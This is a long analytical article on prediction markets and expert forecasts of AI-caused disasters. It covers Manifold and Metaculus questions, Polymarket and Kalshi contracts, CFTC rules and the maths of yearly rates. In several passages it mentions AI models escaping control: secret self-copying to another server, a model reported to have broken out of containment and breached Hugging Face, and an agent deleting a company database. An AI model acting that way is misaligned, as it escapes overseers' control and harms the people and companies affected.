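The commenter was right that causes are usually mixed. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot software, and awarded the victims more than $240 million. The crash happened in 2019, so it could not have counted for this market. But a similar case would be hard to resolve, because a jury can divide the blame between a company and a driver, while a Manifold option has to resolve one way or the other.

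Relying on a database would have made the decisions more predictable, but questions might then have resolved Yes too easily. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, listed 362 incidents in 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to the organisation Globaia. An entry shows that somebody reported an AI's involvement, which is weaker evidence than a finding that the AI caused the harm.

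### A market that one investor decided

ProjectVictory made the list out of frustration with another market, Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*. That market copied a prediction for 2025 by Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, and its creator promised to resolve it according to Toews's verdict. ProjectVictory wrote that stricter criteria and an independent judgment would have justified betting the market down to 20%. The market stood at 48% on 28 April 2025, with 14 traders, and at 40% on 30 October, with 18.

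Toews (2025), in *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, marked the prediction as wrong, so the market's rules require it to resolve No. On that outcome, the Brier score is 0.23 for the April price and 0.16 for the October price.

An AI secretly copying itself to another server would have fulfilled the prediction, even without any deaths or damage. Toews decided that the Chinese espionage campaign, in which hackers used Anthropic's model Claude against their targets, did not qualify because people had chosen the goals and Claude had done what they wanted.

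By this reasoning, ProjectVictory's option on serious incidents with misaligned agents, which stood at 47% in May, probably ended as No too, because it required the same kind of behaviour and also some real harm. But a different judge could have disagreed with Toews, because ProjectVictory's definition mentions the intentions of users "or developers", and Claude's developer had certainly not intended the model to hack anyone.

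### Two markets for 2026

Manifold's market on a $100 million loss-of-control incident in 2026 rose from 22% on 19 April to 25% on 9 May. The rise is weak evidence about the risk, because only three new traders joined and volume grew by only about Ṁ100. One commenter found it hard to imagine an AI that could do so much damage without also being able to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. If that is right, a Yes would mean that an AI had this ability, and not just that it had caused a costly accident.

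Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers companies worth over $10 billion. It resolves YES if an AI agent that insiders started for a harmless purpose does more than $1 billion of damage, bankrupts the company, or halves its market value from the lowest point earlier that year. In the creator's example, an agent meant to answer customers' questions deletes an important database. The probability was 21% on 19 April, with seven traders.

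The agent has to do the damage itself. A trader who had just bet Ṁ100 on No asked what would happen if the coding tool Claude Code introduced a bug that cost $1 billion. The creator then added a rule that buggy code counts only if the agent deploys it without human approval. Another commenter observed that this rule excludes most of the likely near-misses.

The two prices on 19 April are hard to reconcile. Almost any event that meets the company market's criteria would also do more than $100 million of damage and so count in the loss-of-control market, which mainly excludes disasters caused by an agent working as designed. The loss-of-control market should also cover many events that the company market leaves out, such as smaller losses and damage to governments, yet its price was only one point higher. The company market's price is the more doubtful of the two because that market had seven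 traders.

No price from autumn 2026 seems to be available for either market, and both were due to close on 31 December. If no qualifying incident had happened and the risk had stayed constant, the 25% price from early May would have fallen to about 3% by 5 December as the deadline approached, and the 21% price from mid-April to about 2%. A higher price in December would suggest that traders had a particular incident in mind.

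One candidate is the OpenAI model that broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The escape fits the loss-of-control market's definition, so that market's outcome would depend on whether anyone documented $100 million of damage by the end of the year. The breach would fit the company market poorly, because Hugging Face's own staff had not started the agent that attacked it. The cyberattacks of that autumn are weaker candidates for both markets, because criminals intended the harm.

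### What the No answers say about an 80% forecast

Five of the questions on cyberattacks resolved No after final forecasts of 5% or less. Suppose forecasters had given each a 0.5% chance when the true chance was 5%. If the questions were independent, all five would still have resolved No 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77), compared with 98% if the true chance was 0.5%. Five No resolutions are therefore too few to distinguish accurate forecasts of 0.5% from forecasts that were ten times too low.

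The five questions were also not independent. Four had the same deadline, and a single well-documented AI cyberattack in 2024 could have settled more than one, so together they are closer to one or two independent tests than to five.

Even a long run of independent questions that resolved No would only test low forecasts. Checking whether 80% forecasts are well calibrated takes many questions with forecasts near 80%. A forecaster who gives 1% to every question about an AI disaster would have scored almost perfectly on the cyberattack questions, and could still be badly wrong about 2032.

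The two kinds of forecast are consistent. Metaculus's 80% chance of an AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 implied a yearly chance of about 23% in October 2025. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster on any particular day is about 0.07%, so someone who accepted the 80% would have been nearly certain of No on the last day of a one-year question. They would also have put the chance of a full year without a disaster at 77%, and of two years in a row at 59%.

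Forecasts in the middle of the range are more informative. The LLM question had an average forecast of 44% and the Toews market had an April price of 48%, and both resolved No. If both forecasts were well calibrated and the events were independent, both would resolve No 29% of the time (0.56 × 0.52), so these results are only weak evidence that forecasters overestimate new kinds of AI incident.

The LLM question's criteria give a better reason to doubt the 80%. The question required only a single death or $10 million of damage, a hundredth of what the 2032 question requires, and it counted attacks that people ordered. Fifteen months still passed without a Yes. But the question covered only cyberattacks, and the models of 2024 were far less capable than those of 2026.

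The answer may have been No because criminals rarely used LLMs for serious attacks in 2024, or because they did and nobody could prove it. Better models could quickly make such attacks more common, but they would not solve the problem of proof. Proof is also an obstacle for the 2032 question, because investigators would have to show that the AI behaved unexpectedly and that human negligence was not to blame.

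## What the real-money exchanges offer

As of early December 2026, neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have ever listed a contract on deaths or large-scale damage from AI. *Probability of AI caused disaster* also surveys forecasts from only Manifold and Metaculus. Polymarket and Kalshi do have contracts on AI companies, AI share prices and whether an AI will face criminal charges.

### The nearest contracts

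Polymarket's "Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?" stood at 8% in June 2026, with about $6,500 of open interest. Unlike volume, open interest includes only the money in positions that traders still hold. The Yes shares were worth about $520 in total (8% of $6,500) and the No shares about $5,980.

A criminal charge is a poor measure of harm. Prosecutors charge people and companies, so an AI could cause thousands of deaths without being charged. A prosecutor might also bring a test case against an AI over minor harm.

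Far more money is on an AI market crash. According to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, a page on a site that tracks both exchanges, Polymarket's contract on an AI industry downturn by the end of 2026 stood at 21.2% on 3 June, with a volume of $2.27 million. Only about $1,500 of that came from the previous 24 hours. The contract resolves Yes if at least three of these six events happen:

- Nvidia's share price falls to half its peak.
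- A fund of chip-makers' shares falls 40% from its peak.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company buys OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1 or less for five days.
- The share price of one of five other hardware companies falls to half its peak.

None of these requires an AI to do anything wrong. A terrible AI accident could push share prices down far enough, but so could disappointing profits.

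The rules are unclear in places, even with millions of dollars at stake. The events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean within 90 days of each other or up to 90 days after the deadline. ClearMarket gave the rules a C for clarity because they rely on several sources but don't specify which to follow if those sources conflict.

Traders also bet on what AI companies are worth. By 4 November 2026, the volume of Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had reached $319,365 in 11 weeks. The favourite among its eight outcomes, a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, was at 65.5%. A Yes share in that outcome cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, so a trader who bought both would have paid $1.056 for a pair worth $1. The extra 5.6 cents reflects the gap between buying and selling prices, a sign of limited liquidity even though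 the contract's volume was about 50 times the open interest on criminal charges.

These sums are tiny compared with sports betting. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reported about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025. An exchange therefore has little commercial reason to offer a contract on AI disasters, which would need long, careful rules and might not pay out for years.

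### What US law allows

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that list event contracts, which pay out according to whether something happens. An exchange can certify that a contract follows the rules and list it one business day later, without asking for permission.

The CFTC can block some contracts under section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act. The text, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, lets the CFTC decide that a contract is "contrary to the public interest" if it involves any of the following:

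- activity that is unlawful under federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- a similar activity that the CFTC has added by rule.

Congress added this provision in 2010. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote it, wanted to prevent markets that would let people "profit from devastating events", according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, a rule proposed in June 2026. The law allows the CFTC to block such contracts but doesn't require it to. By the time of the proposal, the CFTC had used this power twice, both times to block contracts about elections rather than violence.

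In May 2024, the CFTC proposed to ban every contract in the listed categories, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026. According to *Game Plan or Game Changer?*, by the law firm Katten, CFTC staff reminded exchanges the next month of the agency's power over contracts on assassination, war and terrorism. In June, the CFTC proposed a case-by-case test instead of the ban, and it approved the final version on 4 December. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

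EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reported that, under the final rule, the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and send the exchange its concerns by day 15. The exchange can respond with changes or safeguards by day 30. If the CFTC has issued no order by day 90, the contract can stay listed, unless the exchange has agreed to an extension.

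AI accidents are not on the list of activities. Gayed explains that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity. A contract on deaths from faulty medical software would therefore probably avoid a review, at least if the rules excluded criminal acts.

A contract on AI deaths in general would be riskier for an exchange. In the June proposal, the CFTC treated a neutrally worded contract as involving war, terrorism or assassination if any of these could make it resolve Yes. Its example was a contract on whether the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would leave office, which involves assassination unless its rules exclude assassination as a way of leaving. It is unclear whether the final rule kept this provision.

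If it did, the attribution rule could determine whether the CFTC reviews an AI contract. The rules of the Manifold market based on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definition would be a problem, because drone strikes in a war could make it resolve Yes. Metaculus's malfunction questions would be safer, since they exclude disasters that a human ordered.

Contracts on AI cyberattacks would be harder to list. The proposal counts a politically motivated cyberattack as terrorism, and gives the example of one that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than a day. An attack by ordinary criminals would count as unlawful activity. It is less clear how the proposal would classify a break-in to a company's servers by an AI acting without anyone's instructions, because criminal law applies to people and companies.

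By contrast, a contract on whether an AI faces criminal charges should pass the test. The CFTC's closest example is a contract on whether Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud, would be convicted. That contract would not involve unlawful activity, because it would settle based on the court's judgment rather than the fraud.

Polymarket has no contract on AI disasters, and low demand or the difficulty of proving that AI caused a disaster seems a more likely explanation than US law. The company sends US traders to a separate site, and in March 2026 it had heavily traded contracts on whether Iran's regime would survive American military strikes. It could presumably list one on a deadly AI accident too.

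### Contracts that the exchanges withdrew

Polymarket sometimes removes contracts it has already listed. In 2026, it offered "Nuclear weapon detonation by …?" for a few hours, and trading volume came close to $1 million. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, Polymarket then took the unusual step of "archiving" the contract, which left no record of it on the site. Many older contracts remain there after paying out. It is unclear why Polymarket removed this one.

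The trading volume suggests that lack of interest in disasters is not the main obstacle. The nuclear contract attracted about three times as much trading in a few hours as the contract on Anthropic's value did in 11 weeks. Removing the nuclear contract also erased its price history, so nobody can use it to check how good the forecasts were.

Kalshi also backed away from a less deadly subject, flight cancellations. It received approval for contracts on cancellations in July 2026, but Roberts (2026) reported in *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts* that it had called them off after objections on social media. Critics feared that someone would try to shut down an airport to win a bet. Later that month, Kalshi went ahead with a narrower contract on whether more than half of the flights into New York's JFK airport would be cancelled on 22 and 23 October, according to Fortune's *Kalshi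 tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026).

The same fear would apply to many AI incidents, since a hacker might be able to cause one. But markets on cancelled flights are much easier to settle, because anyone can count the cancellations without knowing whether a storm, a strike or an AI system caused them.

### The argument over betting on deaths

Some critics object that these markets pay people when others die. BeSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026), an extract from the news site Protos, describes Polymarket's contracts on who will lead Iran as "assassination markets". White's *Trump Jr.-advised prediction markets invite bets on president's demise* makes a similar complaint about contracts on Donald Trump being "out as president". A killing could decide either kind of contract, even if the contract doesn't mention one.

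Another objection is that the bets turn suffering into entertainment. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, Polymarket users bet more than $1.2 million on the fires' spread, duration and political consequences. The fires directly killed 31 people. One user joked that the betting volume was high enough to start another fire, according to Aeon's *What is the real cost of betting on weather catastrophes?*

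According to Fortune, defenders reply that the prices give useful signals about anything from harvest weather to elections, and that these signals matter more than the social harm of this kind of gambling. The CFTC also expects some traders to use event contracts as a hedge, a bet that pays out when they suffer a loss elsewhere.

The danger that a market will encourage someone to cause harm depends on the size of both the disaster and the market. One dishonest employee might cause a $1 million incident at an AI company, but hardly anyone could cause a million deaths and still benefit from the winnings. Yes buyers together can win no more than the other side has staked. In the contract on criminal charges, that was about $6,000, which is a weak motive for sabotage. A larger market would provide a better forecast, but it would also offer a larger reward for causing the incident.

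Hedging also needs a large market. Suppose a hospital chain would lose $5 million in a major AI failure and could buy Yes shares at 8 cents each. It would need 5 million shares, costing $400,000, and other traders would have to stake $4.6 million on No. No AI contract of that kind exists. Ordinary insurance could cover the same loss without letting strangers bet on it, although an insurer might struggle to price a risk with so little history.

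How useful the prices are depends on their accuracy and on how carefully people interpret them. In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, a critic named Borghesi warns that a price isn't "definitive evidence" that a scientific risk is or is not serious, since it may reflect short-term sentiment or the contract's wording. Polymarket, which its chief executive has called a "global truth machine", has published AI-generated news timelines with many errors and some references to news stories that do not exist, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). A trader who relied on the timelines could bet on an incident that never happened, though the errors do not make the prices wrong.

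Exchanges can use a contract's terms to limit the reward for a death. When Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, died, Kalshi followed its terms and did not pay out on his death. An AI contract could settle on financial damage alone. That would answer part of the moral objection, but the price would no longer forecast deaths.

### Markets on incidents at AI labs

In September 2026, Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind called for outsiders to run markets on incidents at AI labs. These markets could cover events like a model escaping from a test environment, which are much smaller than those covered on Manifold and Metaculus. More markets would resolve each year, so forecasters could build a track record much sooner. They would also avoid most of the objections to betting on deaths.

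Outside control would prevent a lab from deciding whether its own mistake counted, but it would not give outsiders access to information from inside the lab. If a market settled only on incidents that labs had made public, its price would partly reflect how open traders expected the labs to be. A lab that reported every small failure could look more dangerous than a lab that hid a serious failure.

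A lab's employees would have the best information, but they might also be able to cause an incident or delay its disclosure. Letting them bet could therefore make the prices more accurate but also make incidents more likely. Banning them would reduce that danger, but it would also exclude the people who know most, and the ban would be hard to enforce because employees could pass tips to friends. Insider trading is already a concern in markets on AI companies.

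### How the exchanges would settle a disputed incident

Kalshi and Polymarket handle disputes differently. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the facts meet the resolution criteria, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. On Polymarket, approved users propose an outcome, which stands unless someone disputes it. A dispute can lead to a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters must put up some of their UMA, and those on the losing side forfeit part of it.

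The column's example is a contract on whether Khamenei would be out of power, which could depend on whether he had been "prevented from fulfilling his duties". If he had missed a meeting because he was stuck in a lift, someone could have argued that the contract should settle as Yes. Odd cases like this are rare in any one market, but the exchanges settle thousands of markets a month. Disputes over the cause would probably be normal in markets on AI disasters.

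In the hypothetical case of the hospital triage model, one Kalshi employee might have to decide whether the model or the hospital's poor monitoring was the main cause of the 120 deaths. The employee could consult experts and explain the decision, but traders would depend on one company's reading of its own contract.

On Polymarket, each UMA voter would have a financial reason to side with the expected majority. This works well when the facts are clear, because voters can expect most others to report them honestly. If doctors and engineers disagreed about the deaths, voters might instead follow the most common headline. Some might also own shares in the market and gain more from one outcome than they would lose in the vote.

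Both methods would work better if the contract relied on a specific official finding, such as a crash investigator's report that an AI system was the probable cause, because neither Kalshi's staff nor UMA's voters would have to judge the cause themselves. But such reports often take a year or more, so the contract would need a settlement date well after the last day an accident could count. Traders would have to leave their money in it until then.

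## The forecasts on a common scale

In May 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 25% chance that an AI loss of control would do $100 million of damage before the end of the year. In October 2025, Metaculus's forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. The Manifold forecast covers less than eight months and the Metaculus forecast more than six years. When both are converted to yearly rates, Manifold's is higher.

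### From a probability to a yearly rate

Suppose the risk of a disaster is the same every day, and let h be the average number of disasters per year. Divide the year into n equal periods. When n is large, each period has a chance of about h/n of a disaster, so the chance of a year without one is (1 − h/n)^n. This approaches e^(−h) as n grows, so the chance of T years without a disaster is e^(−hT).

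A forecast of P by the deadline leaves a chance of 1 − P that nothing happens. Therefore 1 − P = e^(−hT), and

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

The rate, h, is slightly higher than the chance of at least one disaster in a year, 1 − e^(−h), because a year with two disasters counts twice toward the rate. In October 2025, the 80% forecast had 6.2 years left, which gives a rate of 0.26 a year and a 23% chance of at least one disaster each year.

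An 80% chance over ten years, roughly the time between the 2021 draft of the question and its deadline, gives

h = −ln(0.2) / 10 ≈ 0.16.

With five years left, an unchanged 80% gives a rate of 1.61 / 5, or about 0.32, which is double the earlier rate. A forecast that stays flat as its deadline approaches therefore implies a rising rate. To keep the rate at 0.16, forecasters would have had to lower the 80% to 55% by the halfway point and to 15% with one year to go.

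The one exception is someone who had always expected no risk in the first five years and a rate of 0.32 afterwards. They could have answered 80% at both times without changing their mind. That expectation isn't absurd, because AI systems were much weaker in 2021. But anyone who thought an early disaster was a real possibility should have lowered their forecast when those years passed without one, unless they had found new reasons to worry.

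### Manifold's prices for each year

Eterevsky's market has six deadlines, so its prices also show how traders spread the risk over time. The chance of a disaster in a particular year, if none has happened earlier, is the rise in price over that year divided by the probability that remained at its start. For 2027, the October 2025 prices give

(45% − 25%) / (100% − 25%) ≈ 27%.

The table repeats the calculation for each year, using Manifold's prices from July 2025 and from October. The last column shows what the October prices would have been if each year from 2026 to 2030 had the same chance, about 21%.

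| Year | Chance in that year (July prices) | Chance in that year (October prices) | Actual October price for the end of the year | Price with equal yearly chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% | 18% | 25% | 27% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% | 45% | 42% |
| 2028 | 15% | 16% | 54% | 54% |
| 2029 | 4% | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| 2030 | 36% | 24% | 71% | 71% |

The October pattern is hard to justify. A forecaster might expect a dangerous new kind of AI in 2027, which would explain the peak. If 2027 then passed without a disaster, they would have reason to think they had been too worried, which would explain the lower chance for 2028. But the increase to 24% in 2030 would need a separate explanation, and the traders don't give one in their comments.

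The pattern is more likely to be noise. Every price is within three percentage points of what equal yearly chances would give, and traders have little reason to correct such small errors when doing so would tie up their mana for years. The peak also moved from 2030 to 2027 in a few months, while the market gained one trader. The prices support only a rough estimate of about a one-in-five chance each year.

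The 8% price for the end of 2025 is odd in a different way, because with 62 days left it implied a rate of 0.49 a year, more than twice the rate for 2026. At the 2026 rate, the chance for those 62 days would have been about 3%. Perhaps nobody had bothered to correct the price. Some of the 8% may also have been a bet on how Eterevsky would judge past incidents, since the option covers "2025 or earlier" and one commenter thought a qualifying incident had already happened.

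Stranger still, the prices in Manifold's divided market on rogue AI imply a rate of 0.0075 a year between 2050 and 2074 and nearly five times that between 2075 and 2099.

### The main questions side by side

The table below lists the main questions, roughly in order of how large a disaster they require. Each rate covers the period from the forecast date to the deadline. A dash means no figure is available.

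| Question | Threshold | Deadline | What counts as caused by AI | Probability | Yearly rate | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, loss of control | $100 million | End of 2026 | Loss of control, but not misuse | 25%, May 2026 | 0.44 | 26 |
| Manifold, Eterevsky | $1 billion, with each death as $10 million | End of 2030 | The AI's own decisions, even if a human gave the order | 71%, October 2025 | 0.24 | 71 |
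| Metaculus, 100 deaths | 100 deaths or $1 billion | End of 2031 | Malfunctions without orders or negligence | 80%, October 2025 | 0.26 | 141 |
| Manifold, ScroogeMcDuck | 100 deaths | End of 2039 | Malice, recklessness or poor judgement by the AI | 78%, April 2025 | 0.10 | – |
| Manifold, Carlini | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in three days | End of 2026 or 2027 (unclear) | The AI is primarily at fault | 15%, December 2025 | 0.16 or 0.08 | 3 |
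| Manifold, MIT | 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | Use or misuse, if officials or major media blame the AI | 73%, February 2026 | 0.13 | 6 |
| Metaculus, 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | Malfunctions without orders or negligence | 40%, October 2025 | 0.08 | 41 |
| Manifold, $100 billion | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | End of 2029 | Includes misuse and use in conflict | 32%, early 2025 | 0.08 | – |
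| Manifold, $1 trillion | 1 million deaths or $1 trillion | End of 2069 | An "AI related disaster" | 44%, early 2025 | 0.01 | – |
| Manifold, rogue AI | 1 million deaths | End of 2039 | Only actions that the operators could not have predicted | 15%, February 2026 | 0.01 | 8 |
| Samotsvety | 1 million deaths in one year | October 2034 | Includes wars fought with AI | 10%, October 2024 | 0.01 | 6 |

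The two $1 billion disaster forecasts with the most participants have very similar rates, at 0.24 and 0.26. If Eterevsky's market ran for another year at the same average rate, its price for the end of 2031 would be about 77%, against Metaculus's 80%. That agreement is a little suspicious, because Eterevsky's rules on human orders and carelessness are looser, which should make its rate clearly higher. Many people on one or both sites were probably forecasting a general idea of an AI disaster rather than the written criteria.

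On the common scale, the rate implied by ScroogeMcDuck's 78% for 100 deaths is well under half the rate implied by Metaculus's 80%, because ScroogeMcDuck's deadline is eight years later. Financial damage could explain the difference, as it doesn't count in ScroogeMcDuck's market. If both groups held the same beliefs, most of Metaculus's 80% would come from accidents that are expensive but kill fewer than 100 people.

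The $1 trillion market's 44% is higher than the $100 billion market's 32%, but it covers 40 more years, and its yearly rate is only about a sixth of the other's. *Probability of AI caused disaster* concludes from the higher percentage that traders see a relatively high chance of a large disaster after 2030. That may be right, but the higher percentage could also reflect the later deadline.

A constant rate also describes most long forecasts poorly. In October 2024, a Samotsvety forecaster quoted Metaculus as giving a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, with half of all catastrophes coming by 2035. If AI catastrophes follow that timing, the rate is about 0.0025 a year until 2035 and 0.0004 a year for the rest of the century, compared with a constant rate of 0.0007. A constant rate fits questions that end by 2031 better, though AI is changing fast enough that the rate may vary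 even over five years.

### What moved and what stayed still

The only dated figures from 2022 and 2023 are Metaculus's probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which doubled. The figures for the two questions about malfunctions start in October 2024.

The clearest change since then has been in the 1,000-death question, whose rate doubled from 0.04 in early 2025 to 0.08 that October, though a few forecasters could have caused this. The rate for the 100-death question rose only from 0.23 to 0.26, entirely because the deadline was closer. Eterevsky's price for the end of 2030 stayed at 71% from April to October 2025, so its rate also rose only because the deadline was closer, from 0.22 to 0.24.

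Several of the other movements mean almost nothing because so few people were trading. The MIT market's rate rose from 0.12 to 0.13 as its traders increased from three to six. The loss-of-control market's rate rose from 0.35 to 0.44 in under three weeks, but only three people had joined. Manifold's rogue-AI prices stayed the same only because nobody traded.

The forecast on Metaculus's question about AI as the cause of a global catastrophe fell from 40% to 25%, and this change had the most forecasters behind it. Forecasts for mid-sized disasters held steady or rose. The evidence therefore doesn't show that crowds simply became more worried as AI improved.

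### An expert panel's forecast

The mid-2026 survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the general public gave 35%.

The institute also asked when such an event would come, assuming that one happens. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies

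0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16,

or a 16% chance by 2031. The same calculation gives 31% by 2035. These are products of two medians, so the typical expert's own answer could be somewhat higher or lower. If "by 2031" leaves out 2031 itself, the extra year would raise the first figure to about 19%.

Unlike Eterevsky's traders, the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over time. Their answers imply rates of about 0.03 a year until the end of 2031, 0.05 for the next four years, and 0.04 from then until 2050. Metaculus's rate of 0.26 for the 100-death question is almost nine times the experts' rate for the period to the end of 2031.

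#### The $1 billion threshold

The panel's question requires 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while Metaculus's requires 100 deaths or $1 billion. Anyone who believes both forecasts must give at least a 64% chance (Metaculus's 80% minus the panel's 16%) to an accident that costs between $1 billion and $100 billion and kills fewer than 50 people.

That is plausible. If disasters became about three times as common for each tenfold reduction in damage, a threshold a hundred times lower would be crossed about nine times as often. Death tolls across all kinds of disasters roughly follow this pattern. Financial losses from AI may not, and the panel's event can also qualify through deaths, but the $1 billion threshold could still explain most of the gap.

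That can't explain the whole difference between the forecasts. Metaculus's other question requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, so any event that qualifies there is also large enough for the panel's question. The Metaculus forecast should therefore be below the panel's 16%, but in October 2025 it was 40%. Most of the excess comes from the doubtful rise from 25% to 40%.

#### The wording

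The wording makes the gap harder to explain. The panel most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Metaculus would exclude most cyberattacks and deliberate attacks because a human ordered them, and many infrastructure errors because somebody was negligent.

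The form of the question may matter more. The panel gave one probability for the whole period to 2050 and then divided it between earlier and later years. This approach may lead people to give the next five years a modest share simply because they are a small part of the period. If the institute had asked directly about 2031, the answer might have been higher.

#### The people

Metaculus's forecasters choose their own questions, and people worried about AI disasters are probably more likely to choose this one. The institute selected its panel, so it should have less of this problem, but a selected panel can still be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company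 leaders were slightly too optimistic.

If experts still expect slow progress, their 16% may be too low. But a forecaster can be wrong about how quickly AI improves without being wrong about how often it causes accidents. The superforecasters on the panel gave a higher probability than the experts. The survey closed on 10 June, before that autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, which might have changed some answers.

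The 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, were more pessimistic. Axios reported that, over three rounds in late 2025, they gave their top risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. That is higher than the probability the LEAP experts gave to AI-driven events of every kind by 2031, even though a catastrophe in the MIT survey could require a million deaths, compared with 50 for the LEAP events.

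That survey's wider definition of a catastrophe can explain some of this. Its five most severe risks included false information and the concentration of power, neither of which would normally produce a single event with a countable loss. Still, the two groups of experts disagree enough that we can't use expert opinion to judge whether Metaculus's forecasts are too high.

### Forecasts by language models

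In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of disaster forecasts made by language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that AIRO uses four leading models, one from each model family, and publishes their median forecast. The models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat their forecasts every week, and each searches the web and chooses its own sources before forecasting.

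AIRO's incident forecasts cover cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and misaligned AI. An incident can meet a threshold through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold, for example, is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The damage figure is close to the $200 billion in Metaculus's 1,000-death question, but the death toll is 100 times higher.

The questions therefore differ greatly in how much damage counts as equivalent to one death. The figure is $100,000 in Manifold's $100 billion market, $2.2 million on AIRO, $10 million in Eterevsky's market and Metaculus's 100-death question, $200 million in Metaculus's 1,000-death question, and $2 billion in the LEAP question. The higher the figure, the easier it is for an incident to qualify through deaths relative to damage. Converting the forecasts to a shared yearly rate cannot correct for this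 difference.

AIRO also adds up harm from separate incidents, whereas Eterevsky's market requires a single event. This could make a large difference for cybercrime. The median LEAP expert expects that, if AI progresses rapidly, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach $31 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2028 and $70 billion in 2031. Interpolating between those years gives a total of roughly $240 billion by the end of 2030. If all of that counted as AI-related, it would pass $220 billion without any single disaster. Much of it presumably would not count, since reported losses were already nearly $21 billion in 2025.

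The probabilities the institute published with the launch are for a much larger event, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The models gave it a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. Metaculus's two questions on global catastrophes imply about 9% by 2100. That is less than twice the experts' probability, whereas for a mid-sized disaster by 2031 Metaculus's probability is five times theirs. This is another reason to suspect that the $1 billion threshold, and not just a gloomier crowd, helps explain the 80%.

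The models' forecasts also form a more believable pattern than the Manifold prices. They imply a rate of about 1 catastrophe per 10,000 years for the first 12 months, 14 from then to the end of 2030, 29 from then until 2050, and 14 for the rest of the century. Someone could reasonably expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable, and then to shrink if people survive long enough to learn how to control it.

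The models' forecasts differ, although the curve is smooth. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The forecasts also depend on how quickly AI improves. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high if AI scored at the upper quartile of each model's own forecast for a general capability index six months later. The LEAP experts were more sensitive to the speed of progress, giving 0.08% by 2030 if it is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

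AIRO isn't a fully independent check on the human forecasts either. A model that searches the web for evidence about AI disasters may well find Metaculus's 80% or the LEAP survey and adjust its answer towards them.

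## How far thin markets can be trusted

Four of the eleven main forecasts come from fewer than ten people, and only one is known to come from more than a hundred. Before relying on these forecasts, it helps to know how easily one person can move a price and why others might not move it back.

### How one bet moves a price

Suppose a new market is at 50%, its pool holds 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, and someone bets Ṁ100 on Yes. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, each mana bet creates one Yes share and one No share, so the pool briefly holds 1,100 of each. In the simplest version of the rule, the market maker then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two numbers is back to 1,000 × 1,000. That leaves 909 Yes shares in the pool. The trader gets the other 191, and the new price is

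1,100 / (909 + 1,100) ≈ 55%.

In a pool of 100 and 100, the same bet leaves 50 Yes shares and 200 No shares, and the price rises to 200 / 250 = 80%. A new user could place this bet with a tenth of their free mana.

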